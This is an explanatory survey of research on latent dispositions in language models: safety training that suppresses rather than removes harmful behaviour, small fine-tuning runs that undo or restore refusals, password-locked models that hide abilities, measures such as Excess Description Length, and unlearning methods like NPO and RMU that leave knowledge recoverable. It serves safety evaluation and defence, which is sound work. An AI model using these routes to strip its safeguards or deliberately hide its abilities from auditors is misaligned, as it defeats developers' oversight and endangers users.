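# Latent dispositions in language models as a resource for attackers and defenders

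## What a latent disposition is and why it can serve both sides

A latent disposition is a tendency or ability that a language model does not show in normal use but that a small intervention brings out. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposite examples in small versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. After extra safety training, these models gave harmful answers to 0% of the harmful requests in a standard test, a share called the attack success rate. A little further training on 100 everyday instructions and answers, none of them harmful, raised this rate to 85.7% in the worst case, and ten safety examples brought it back to 0%.

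Neither step taught the models much. A hundred harmless examples contain no instructions for fraud or arson, so the harmful answers must have come from something already in the models. Ten safety examples cannot cover every kind of harmful request, so some ability to recognise such requests probably survived the damage. This is uncertain because a model that refused everything would also score 0%, and the researchers' general knowledge tests would not necessarily catch it. Both models are small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

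Still, the pair illustrates how training often suppresses a behaviour in a language model without removing what produces it, so a small further intervention can bring the behaviour back. That helps an attacker who wants the harmful behaviour and a defender who wants the safe one, though not necessarily equally. Revival means bringing back a suppressed behaviour, whoever does it and whether the behaviour is harmful or safe.

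### How developers make a model, and who can change it

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished model is in practice a very large file of weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, including dangerous knowledge unless someone filtered the data. In post-training, which takes less computation, developers give the base model good answers to imitate and reward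 it for outputs that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning here mostly means further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. All these stages adjust the same weights, so later fine-tuning can disturb the effects of safety training even if nobody intends it to.

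Most people use a model by sending text to a company's service and getting text back. The weights stay on the company's computers, and the company can put filters around the model, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that goes wrong. Some companies also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer uses the changed model without holding its weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone who has the weights can trivially disable any external filter. They can also tamper with the model itself, which means changing its weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing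 text) rather than the prompt.

### Capabilities, tendencies and dispositions

Being able to do something and tending to do it are different properties, and safety training often changes only the tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, more is always better. The probability of success on a task is

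P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A propensity, their word for a systematic tendency to produce a certain behaviour, can also be too strong. So they multiply two such curves,

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

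and the result is high only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance of $30 is worth most on average. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, although either may be perfectly able to work out the expected values. In their experiments, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than measurements of either alone.

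Refusal fits this description quite well. Safety training tries to make a model refuse often enough that it won't help with arson, but not so often that it turns away a chemistry student. It can do this without changing what the model knows about chemistry.

"Disposition" covers both abilities and tendencies. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper in formal ontology, defines a capability as a disposition in which someone has an interest. It accepts the odd consequence that whether something counts as a capability can depend on whose interests are considered. Its example is a sociopath's lack of conscience, which most people would not call a capability. The definition is debatable as philosophy, but it is useful here because the same disposition, with no change to the model, can be an asset to one party and a liability to another. Knowledge of how to make a toxin is an asset to an attacker and a liability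 to the developer, while a readiness to refuse helps the developer and hinders the attacker.

### Suppression and removal

Much of the vocabulary for what happens to an unwanted disposition comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge. The forget set is the data whose content this training is meant to erase. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of the chosen data on the model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target information in the model's outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term "machine unlearning", sets a demanding standard for removal: the model must match one retrained without the forget set. The paper adds that even the retrained model may produce some of the unwanted content if the remaining data also contain it. A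 model may therefore hold the knowledge without producing it, or still produce some of it after losing everything the forget set contributed.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model's outputs reveal so little about what is inside it. The paper divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations of a text, and a decoder, which turns them into words. If training makes the decoder insensitive to a piece of hazardous knowledge, very little information about that knowledge may reach the output. How much remains in the representations depends only on the backbone, and a training method can succeed in changing the outputs without changing the backbone.

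How much a latent disposition matters depends on the adversary. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats suppressing the behaviour as enough against someone who can only send the model prompts under standard conditions. For stronger adversaries, it also requires reducing the material in the model's internal representations, or "true forgetting", which means making the model equivalent to one that never saw the data.

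For attackers and defenders, the practical measure is how much effort it takes to bring a behaviour back. Suppression is training that stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves in the weights what produces it. A behaviour has been removed if it can return only when the model learns it again with about the original effort. The behaviour that returns must also be the real one. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of networks that report which attributes an input has, points out that a recovered detector has to tell inputs with the attribute from inputs without it, so raising its output is not enough. Likewise, if a model stops refusing chemistry questions but answers them with fluent nonsense, it has lost a refusal without recovering the ability to do chemistry.

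### Latent for whom, and at what price

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful informal account of abilities that a model has but does not show. Its experiments used models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if such a prompt exists but they do not know it.

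Whether a disposition is "hidden" thus depends on what somebody knows. The definition of "possesses" also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the definition covers what someone misusing a model through a service could exploit by prompting, but leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning would easily bring out. Users with the weights or with fine-tuning access could exploit these omitted capabilities, which make up most of the problem for open-weight models.

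A definition of a latent disposition should specify the intervention that brings it out and the resources this takes. Take a model M, a behaviour d and a class of interventions I, such as "prompts" or "fine-tuning". Let C(M, d, I) be the smallest amount of resources with which an intervention in I can make M reliably show d, measured in examples, computation, money or skilled labour. Then d is latent in M *relative to I and a budget B* if M does not show d in normal use and C(M, d, I) is at most B.

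The budget B needs an upper limit, because otherwise almost any disposition would count as latent. Casper and colleagues write, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone", and enough data can also teach a model things it never knew. B must therefore be well below the effort needed to teach d to a comparable model that never learned it. If C is close to that level, we should call d removed or absent, not latent. In practice, researchers can only find an upper bound on C, because someone may later find a way to bring out d with less effort.

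Three cases show how the definition works.

- **A model that answers only under role-play.** It declines a request put plainly and complies when the user asks it to speak as a character in a story. The behaviour is latent relative to prompts at a budget of a few minutes, so anyone with a chat window can reach it. In the terms of Greenblatt and colleagues the model possesses the capability, which stays hidden from an auditor who never thinks of role-play.

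- **A model that needs ten training examples.** Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, cite an earlier finding that ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid the safety training of a GPT model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Suppose that no prompt had got the same answers. The behaviour would then not be latent relative to prompts at all, and yet latent relative to fine-tuning at a trivial budget. The attacker did not need the weights, so the important boundary here runs between people who can fine-tune and people who can only prompt. It works for defenders too: Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in a damaged 8-billion-parameter Llama with a single safety example.

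- **A model that needs a textbook.** Its pretraining data contained no virology, and it answers questions in the field only after someone trains it on a virology course or puts the book in the prompt. The book does the work that the dictionary does in the French example. The ability was not latent, whatever the user's access, because the intervention supplied it.

The ten examples elicit what a model already has, whereas the textbook teaches it something new. Real cases often combine the two. If a model knows general microbiology but lacks a few hazardous details, a short document both elicits its existing knowledge and teaches it those details.

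### Early evidence that suppressed content stays inside

If safety training mostly suppresses unwanted behaviour, traces of that behaviour should remain inside a model even when its output is safe. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, looked for such traces in two open-weight chat models, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. These models process text layer by layer and normally produce words only from the last layer. The researchers took harmful requests that each model had refused (169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna) and had the model begin its answer from one of its earliest layers instead. Human raters found that both models gave more harmful answers than before, Vicuna especially. The models also gave more answers too garbled to be informative, and the raters agreed only modestly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

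A further experiment found a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests when it describes harmful information as recoverable "most of the time". On 100 harmful requests reworded to sound innocent, Llama 2 responded to 39% without intervention and 40% when the answer started from the best single earlier layer. The figure reached 55% only when the researchers counted a request as answered if any of the later layers they tried produced a response. They take this as a sign that different layers guard against different requests, but some of the rise could simply come from making a dozen or so attempts instead of one. Another language model scored the answers on whether they started or showed willingness to respond, so an answer could count even if it was wrong or useless. The intervention also affects only the first piece of the answer, after which the model continues writing normally. It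 is therefore safer to conclude that the model could still produce harmful text once its opening was disturbed than that its early layers contained finished harmful text.

The same paper illustrates why access matters. Prompting Llama 2 to comply left its response rate almost unchanged, at 38%. Editing its internal activations to change how it represented the user raised the rate to as much as 53%. Of these two interventions, only the one that requires access to the weights drew out more of the model's willingness to answer.

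Newer work finds that fine-tuning also leaves behind something defenders can use. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers eight models whose refusals weakened to varying degrees under harmless fine-tuning. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, could still separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before when it read the activations at the request itself. Immediately before the answer begins, the separation shrank, especially in the models that had become more compliant (a rank correlation of −0.87). The recognition of harm seems to survive while its connection to the answer weakens. Models don't always use a signal that a probe can read, but the ten safety examples of Guo and colleagues suggest that very little training can reconnect this one to the answer.

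## Telling revival apart from new learning

When a model behaves differently after fine-tuning, the training may have elicited the new behaviour or taught it. Sometimes the training data show which, as with the hundred harmless examples Guo and colleagues used. But the data usually contain examples of the behaviour that appears. If a model solves organic chemistry problems after being fine-tuned on fifty of them, the examples may have taught it the chemistry or brought out what it had learned in pretraining.

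Whether a behaviour is revived or newly learned affects who can bring it about. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, but they face a higher and more predictable barrier if the capability is absent. The same applies to defenders who want to restore a safe behaviour.

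### Why accuracy before and after is not enough

Two models could both score 20% on a chemistry test and 80% after the same fine-tuning, but for different reasons. One may have learned chemistry in pretraining and had it suppressed by later training, while the other had no training on chemistry before the fine-tuning. The scores alone are not enough to tell which model is which. Further gains from more data would not settle the question either, because more data can raise accuracy in both cases.

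Counting training examples helps a little, because eliciting an existing ability should take fewer examples than teaching a new one. But examples differ in how much information they contain. A multiple-choice answer with four equally likely options carries two bits, while a page of worked algebra may carry hundreds. A model can also memorise its examples without getting better at new problems.

To check any such measure, researchers need a model that they know has the ability. They can't be sure of this with ordinary safety-trained models. Several early studies undid safety training with a few examples, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is not necessarily clear whether such fine-tuning elicits hidden capabilities or teaches them again. Their password-locked models avoid this ambiguity because the researchers hide the ability themselves.

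### How a password lock works

The design starts from two policies, meaning two ways of answering the same problems. The strong policy, π_strong, answers well and the weak policy, π_weak, answers badly. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tune a capable model on the combined dataset

D_lock = {(x, y) : y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ~ π_strong(x)},

where x is a problem, y is an answer drawn from the policy, and pwd is the password, placed at both ends of the prompt. The model learns to imitate the strong policy when the password is there and the weak one when it isn't. Most of the weak examples carried a wrong password, so the model had to learn the particular phrase and could not just react to any odd sentence around the problem.

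Most of the strong answers came from versions of the capable model, which had about 7 billion parameters, after extra training on the task. The weak answers came from a smaller model, usually with 1 billion parameters. Small models often make no real attempt at a hard problem, so the researchers first trained this one to imitate the strong policy. Its answers then looked like attempts but were mostly wrong.

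The researchers used four main tasks. For code generation, the model had to solve 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. The maths task had 12,500 problems that call for written reasoning. For code critiques, GPT-4 had put a mistake into each of 3,726 working programs and explained it, and the model had to explain the same mistake. A critique counted as correct if another model measured its meaning as close enough to that of GPT-4's explanation. The last task used 15,439 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

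They then tried to unlock each model without the password, using problems that had not been used to lock it, and tested the result on a third set. If the unlocked model did as well without the password as the locked model did with it, they had recovered the whole hidden ability.

Their first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. For code and maths, GPT-4 provided the demonstrations. For critiques, they came from GPT-4's original explanations, and for MMLU, from the answer key. The second method was reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds, so the grader had to judge 32,000 answers.

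### What unlocked the models

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where the answer is one letter, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer contains more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. Fine-tuning worked on MMLU even though the locked model had learned to disregard the correctly answered question already included in each prompt.

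Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock others. The researchers gave some models a different password for each subject and then fine-tuned them on 512 demonstrations from one subject alone. Performance in the other subjects usually rose about as much as if the demonstrations had covered all of them, although on MMLU this varied by subject. In one model with locks on both code and maths, demonstrations in one field improved performance in the other. Locking with multiple passwords had worked less well, as the models did somewhat better than intended without the passwords and somewhat worse with them. Even so, the result is hard to explain as new learning, because programming demonstrations contain little mathematics and resemble maths demonstrations mainly in having correct answers.

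A sanity check supports the same conclusion. When the researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak policy, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers are unlikely to have taught the models to give better ones, so the extra training probably disturbed the lock. The effect was much too small to account for the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can slightly weaken this kind of suppression.

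Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It needs occasional good attempts to strengthen, and these were rarer when the weak policy was worse. The 1-billion-parameter model was so poor at maths that a model locked to imitate it rarely produced a correct solution, so reinforcement learning did worse there. When the researchers locked models to produce random fragments of text, reinforcement learning generally had no good attempts to strengthen, but demonstrations unlocked those models almost as efficiently as the others. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations and then switching to reinforcement learning also worked well, often in fewer steps.

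Training on demonstrations did not fully recover the hidden ability in two situations. On code critiques, the models never reached the ceiling when they trained on GPT-4's explanations, however many they saw. They came close when they trained on critiques from the strong policy itself, so they had the ability, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor fit for it. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below the ceiling. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. More generally, an auditor whose demonstrations are worse than the hidden ability may underestimate it.

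### Harder locks and natural suppression

A lock added by a little fine-tuning may simply be easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models of 18 million parameters that applied sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock afterwards, while others trained on the locked data from the beginning. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, and more locking data also made the first group's locks harder to remove. Still, a small number of demonstrations was enough to unlock every model.

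A lock's strength against one kind of intervention is a poor guide to its strength against another. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock with circuit-breaking, which trains a model in a way that disrupts the internal representations behind an unwanted output. Prompting could still recover the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, both from these models and from ordinary password-locked ones. On code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. *Locket* (2025) reports a method for locking individual features of a model that withstands adversarial prompts more consistently than password-locking, though Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that they made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts. The attacks on *Locket*'s method change only the prompt, so they don't show how much fine-tuning the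 lock would withstand.

Natural suppression differs from all of these because a real model may withhold an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways, whereas a password lock can be a simple switch. Earlier work had found, for example, that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The researchers did test something closer to this, using models that were good at maths in English but bad at it in Spanish with plainer notation, and a few correct Spanish answers again unlocked them.

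Two further differences probably make artificial locks unrealistically easy to open. The strong policy was trained specifically on the task, so the hidden ability may be easier to elicit than one that developed naturally. The weak policy had also learned to imitate the strong one, so reinforcement learning has some good attempts to reward that a real model might never make.

The experiments show that a large ability can disappear from a model's normal behaviour and come back after one demonstration. They don't show how hard it is to revive any particular natural disposition. A failed attempt to unlock an ability also doesn't prove that the ability is absent. An ordinary model, such as one that has gone through unlearning, has no password that would reveal how much remains.

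### Excess Description Length

One alternative is to measure how much information a model takes in while it learns. Donoway and colleagues do this with the loss that training already computes. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is therefore 3 bits when p is one in eight, and 0.2 bits when p is 87%.

Let θ₀ be the model's parameters before fine-tuning, θᵢ its parameters after i training examples, and θ* its final parameters. The Excess Description Length, or EDL, of a run with n examples is

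EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

The sum adds up the loss on each example just before the model first trains on it. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source.

The paper explains the formula with a story in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one by one in a code based on the model's current predictions, so a well-predicted answer takes few bits. After each answer, both train their copies in the same way, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice. The sum in the formula is the length of Alice's whole message in bits. The term after the minus sign is the number of bits needed to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the part of the message that the model has absorbed in a form that helps with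 new questions.

Suppose a model's losses on four examples are 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final test loss is 0.2. The losses total 4.0 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 gives an EDL of 3.2 bits. A second model also starts at 3.0 and finishes at 0.2, but its loss falls evenly over 40 examples. Its average loss is 1.6, so its losses total 64 bits, and subtracting 40 × 0.2 = 8 gives an EDL of 56 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same losses for both models, although the second absorbed more than seventeen times as much information.

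The way EDL grows with the size of the training set is also informative. Suppose that we stop each run at various points, that the test loss there equals the loss on the next example, and that it stays at 0.2 once it gets there. Dividing the EDL by the number of examples gives:

| Examples used | First model (bits per example) | Second model (bits per example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
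| 10 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 1.4 |

The first model gets nearly everything it needs from the first example. By the end of a short run, the second model has not yet turned most of what its early examples contained into skill at answering new questions. Donoway and colleagues expect the first pattern from elicitation, with EDL per example falling throughout, but expect that in teaching it may rise before it falls.

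A simple model of teaching shows where the rise comes from. Say a subject consists of K separate facts, each example covers one fact at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. After n examples, the model has missed a share of about e^(−n/K) of the facts, and the EDL per example works out at

EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

This peaks at about n = 1.79K. With K = 100 facts, the examples are most productive on average when there are about 180 of them, and further examples mostly repeat what the model has already seen.

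Elicitation is more like choosing between a few rules that the model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants. Even a yes-or-no answer can provide several bits of information. If a model gives equal weight to eight rules, seven of which predict "no", then a "yes" has a probability of one in eight, so seeing one gives the model 3 bits and rules out all but one rule. This may be why one demonstration was so effective on the password-locked models, which already had both a good and a bad way of answering and only needed to switch.

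Shuffling the training answers at random provides a useful check on EDL. A model may memorise the shuffled answers, but that won't help it with new questions, so the EDL should be close to zero. Formatting can also affect the measurement. A model that has to begin every reply with "The answer is" learns this quickly, and the early drop in loss can look like elicitation of the skill itself, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer and leaving out the formatting.

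The measure can also mistake new learning for elicitation, which matters for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model knows everything about opening a certain safe except its ten-digit code. The code contains at most about 33 bits, and one training example can supply it. Because so few bits produce such a large gain in performance, this would look like elicitation, even though the training supplied the missing information. Rare knowledge is also hard to detect. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of all questions improves the average by only π · Δ, so a rule that matters for one question in a hundred hardly shows unless somebody tests those questions separately.

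EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons should keep the method fixed. Its theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. It measures how much a model's predictions improve, but not whether the improvement comes from understanding or from a statistical shortcut.

### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a capability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new capability took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

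The best evidence that these patterns reflect prior knowledge comes from experiments that change what a model knows. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, and then measured EDL on a task that required it. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. As with the password locks, the researchers knew the model had the ability because they had taught it. The preview covers Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is an open question how cleanly the patterns separate in much larger models.

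Another way to measure elicitation is to limit how much of the model may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer.

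In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further, using reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%, compared with about 95% for larger updates. Twenty-six bytes are too few to store a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model. The size of the gain is uncertain, because in a separate comparison, with a different training set and baseline scores from earlier work, the same model started at 88% and 13 numbers brought it to 92%. Averaged over six maths tests of varying difficulty, though, adjusting 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full training.

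Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same limit, reaching only 83% with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information each method gives the model. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, all of it about success. A demonstration carries far more, but much of this is wording and style, and the model has no way to separate the parts that matter from the rest. Their reinforcement learning changed very few parameters, but it went through thousands of problems several times, so it did not use especially little data or computation. For an attacker or a defender, parameters, data and computation are separate requirements, and a low figure for one doesn't guarantee a low figure for the others.

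*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a different experiment. An add-on with less than half a per cent of a model's parameters matched the accuracy of a model trained with full reinforcement learning on two maths tests. It needed only 100 problems, and the result held for four pairs of models. This is weaker evidence for elicitation than the 13 numbers are. Half a per cent of a large model is still millions of parameters, and the add-on learned by copying the fully trained model's detailed predictions, which contain much more information per problem than a grade does.

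### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to say where elicitation ends. ("Creation" is close to what is called teaching here, but it also includes abilities that a model gains through search or tools.) They start from the idea that post-training makes good answers more likely while keeping the model near its original state. For a question x, let p₀(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y|x) the probability after training. Training then looks for the q that minimises

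F(q) = 𝔼_q[E(x, y)] + β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

E is low for answers that the demonstrations or rewards favour, KL measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. The best q is

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(−E(x, y)/β),

so training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on how good the answer is. It can make a rare answer common, but it has to start from an answer that the model sometimes gives.

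This can produce sudden jumps. Suppose a question has only two possible replies, and the original model gives the correct one once for every thousand times it gives the wrong one. If the correct reply earns a reward that is higher by 1, its odds after training are e^(1/β)/1000. The model is then right about 13% of the time with β = 0.2 and about 96% of the time with β = 0.1. Someone who watched only the score would probably think the model had acquired a new ability, although training had only made a reply it could already give more likely.

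Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can practically produce on a given budget its *accessible support*. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviours inside this support, while creation enlarges it. Some elicited behaviours are ones the model already produces reliably. Others are rare, but can be recognised by giving the original model enough attempts to produce them. Behaviours that require a long chain of individually unlikely steps are harder to reach, and a model may need search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps to produce them. Other behaviours are impossible for the model without new information.

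Li and Liu use this scheme to argue against the common view that a model only imitates under supervised fine-tuning but discovers new behavior under reinforcement learning. Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a model abilities it would never have reached alone, and reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what was already there. Advocates of reinforcement learning can reply that it has produced strategies no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept this but attribute those strategies to combining rewards with search or interaction, which lets the model find things that ordinary sampling would miss.

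Repeated sampling can confirm that a model is capable of a behaviour, but a negative result is weak evidence that the ability is absent if the model may have learned to hide it. For example, a model password-locked to produce random text won't write a working program in any realistic number of attempts, but a few demonstrations restore the ability.

The boundary is also blurry. In the formula, it would lie where p₀ is exactly zero, but language models give nearly every possible text some tiny probability. For this reason, Li and Liu define accessible support relative to a model, a sampling method, a means of evaluation and a budget, and don't offer a single measure of it.

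Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come to a similar view by a different route. They measure a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, and compare the length with and without access to a model's weights:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

C(T_δ) is the program length needed to reach score δ on task T from scratch, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length needed when the program can use the model θ. The difference between them is the information the model contains about the task. A program can include training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure puts different interventions on one scale. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on grade-school maths from below 30% to 72%.

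The length of the program a model needs to show the same ability can change greatly during training. After pretraining, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The 6-gigabyte figure is probably far too high, because it is roughly the size of the whole model and a shorter program may exist that nobody found. The post-training data also included practice material for this test. It is still plausible that post-training shortened the program needed, but the measurements don't show a point at which the ability went from absent to latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cut-off and report the whole trade-off between length and score.

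It seems best to treat the difference between elicitation and teaching as one of degree, with many clear cases at either end. The multiplication experiments show a 10- to 100-fold difference in the information required, which is wide enough for most practical decisions. When a model has only part of an ability, a single label is misleading, and it is more useful to estimate how much information each part would require.

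A more practical baseline than C(T_δ) is how hard it is to teach the ability to a comparable model that never learned it, such as one whose developers filtered the relevant material out of its training data. C(T_δ), the difficulty of the task without any model, would be the natural baseline, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that it is too hard to estimate.

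## Recovering knowledge that was unlearned

Retraining a large model from scratch without some unwanted data is usually too expensive, so developers fine-tune the finished model instead. They want it to lose one body of knowledge and keep the rest, and most methods express this as a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = λ_F · L_F(θ) + λ_R · L_R(θ).

L_F is low when the model's behaviour on the forget set has changed in the desired way, and L_R is low when its behaviour on the retain set, a sample of what it should still know, has stayed the same. The two λs set the relative weight of the two terms. The common methods differ mainly in L_F, which depends on the model's outputs or activations. None of them tests whether the knowledge is still in the weights, so any of them can suppress it without removing it.

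### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the correct next word less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get smaller. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used it to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama forget 100 historical facts. The model lost all of them, but it also lost everything in the retain set, the material it was supposed to keep. Its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, which is no better than guessing. A common fix, called gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

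Preference-style losses slow the ascent down. The best known is negative preference optimisation (NPO). It compares the probability π_θ that the model now gives to a forget-set answer with the probability π₀ that it gave before unlearning:

L_NPO = (2/β) · 𝔼[log(1 + (π_θ/π₀)^β)].

The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π₀^β). This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) points out that the factor never reaches zero, so NPO never completely stops training against a fact, however unlikely the answer has become. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can be used to train the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, which is ordinary safety training on a single topic.

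These losses depend only on probabilities at the model's output. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains how small changes near the output can ruin a model's test scores while the features it computes in earlier layers stay intact.

An unlearned model's outputs often differ from those of a model that never learned the topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. After NPO, the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama rose by a factor of about 10³¹ on hazardous biology and hacking texts, but only 1.1 on general text. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 possible tokens could raise perplexity by a factor of at most about 128,000. The unlearned model must still recognise the hazardous topics, because it gives these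 texts far less probability than uniform guessing would.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal representation of a topic. It uses a fixed random vector u and trains the model with the loss

L_RMU = ‖h_θ(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²,

where h_θ is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation before unlearning, x_F is forget-set text and x_R is retain-set text. The first term pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards a large multiple of u, so the later layers receive mostly noise. The second keeps other activations where they were. The later layers can no longer use what the model knows about the topic, but nothing in the loss requires the weights to lose it.

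RMU also works when the random vector u is replaced with a direction that represents a concept, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting*. They tested the models on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity on which guessing gives about 25%. With a direction for truthfulness, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr dropped from 54.4% to 28.2%, almost as low as with a random vector (25.6%). Its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. With a direction for positive sentiment, it labelled 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. RMU therefore looks much more like redirection than deletion, since the model "forgets" about equally well when its activations on the topic are sent to such different places.

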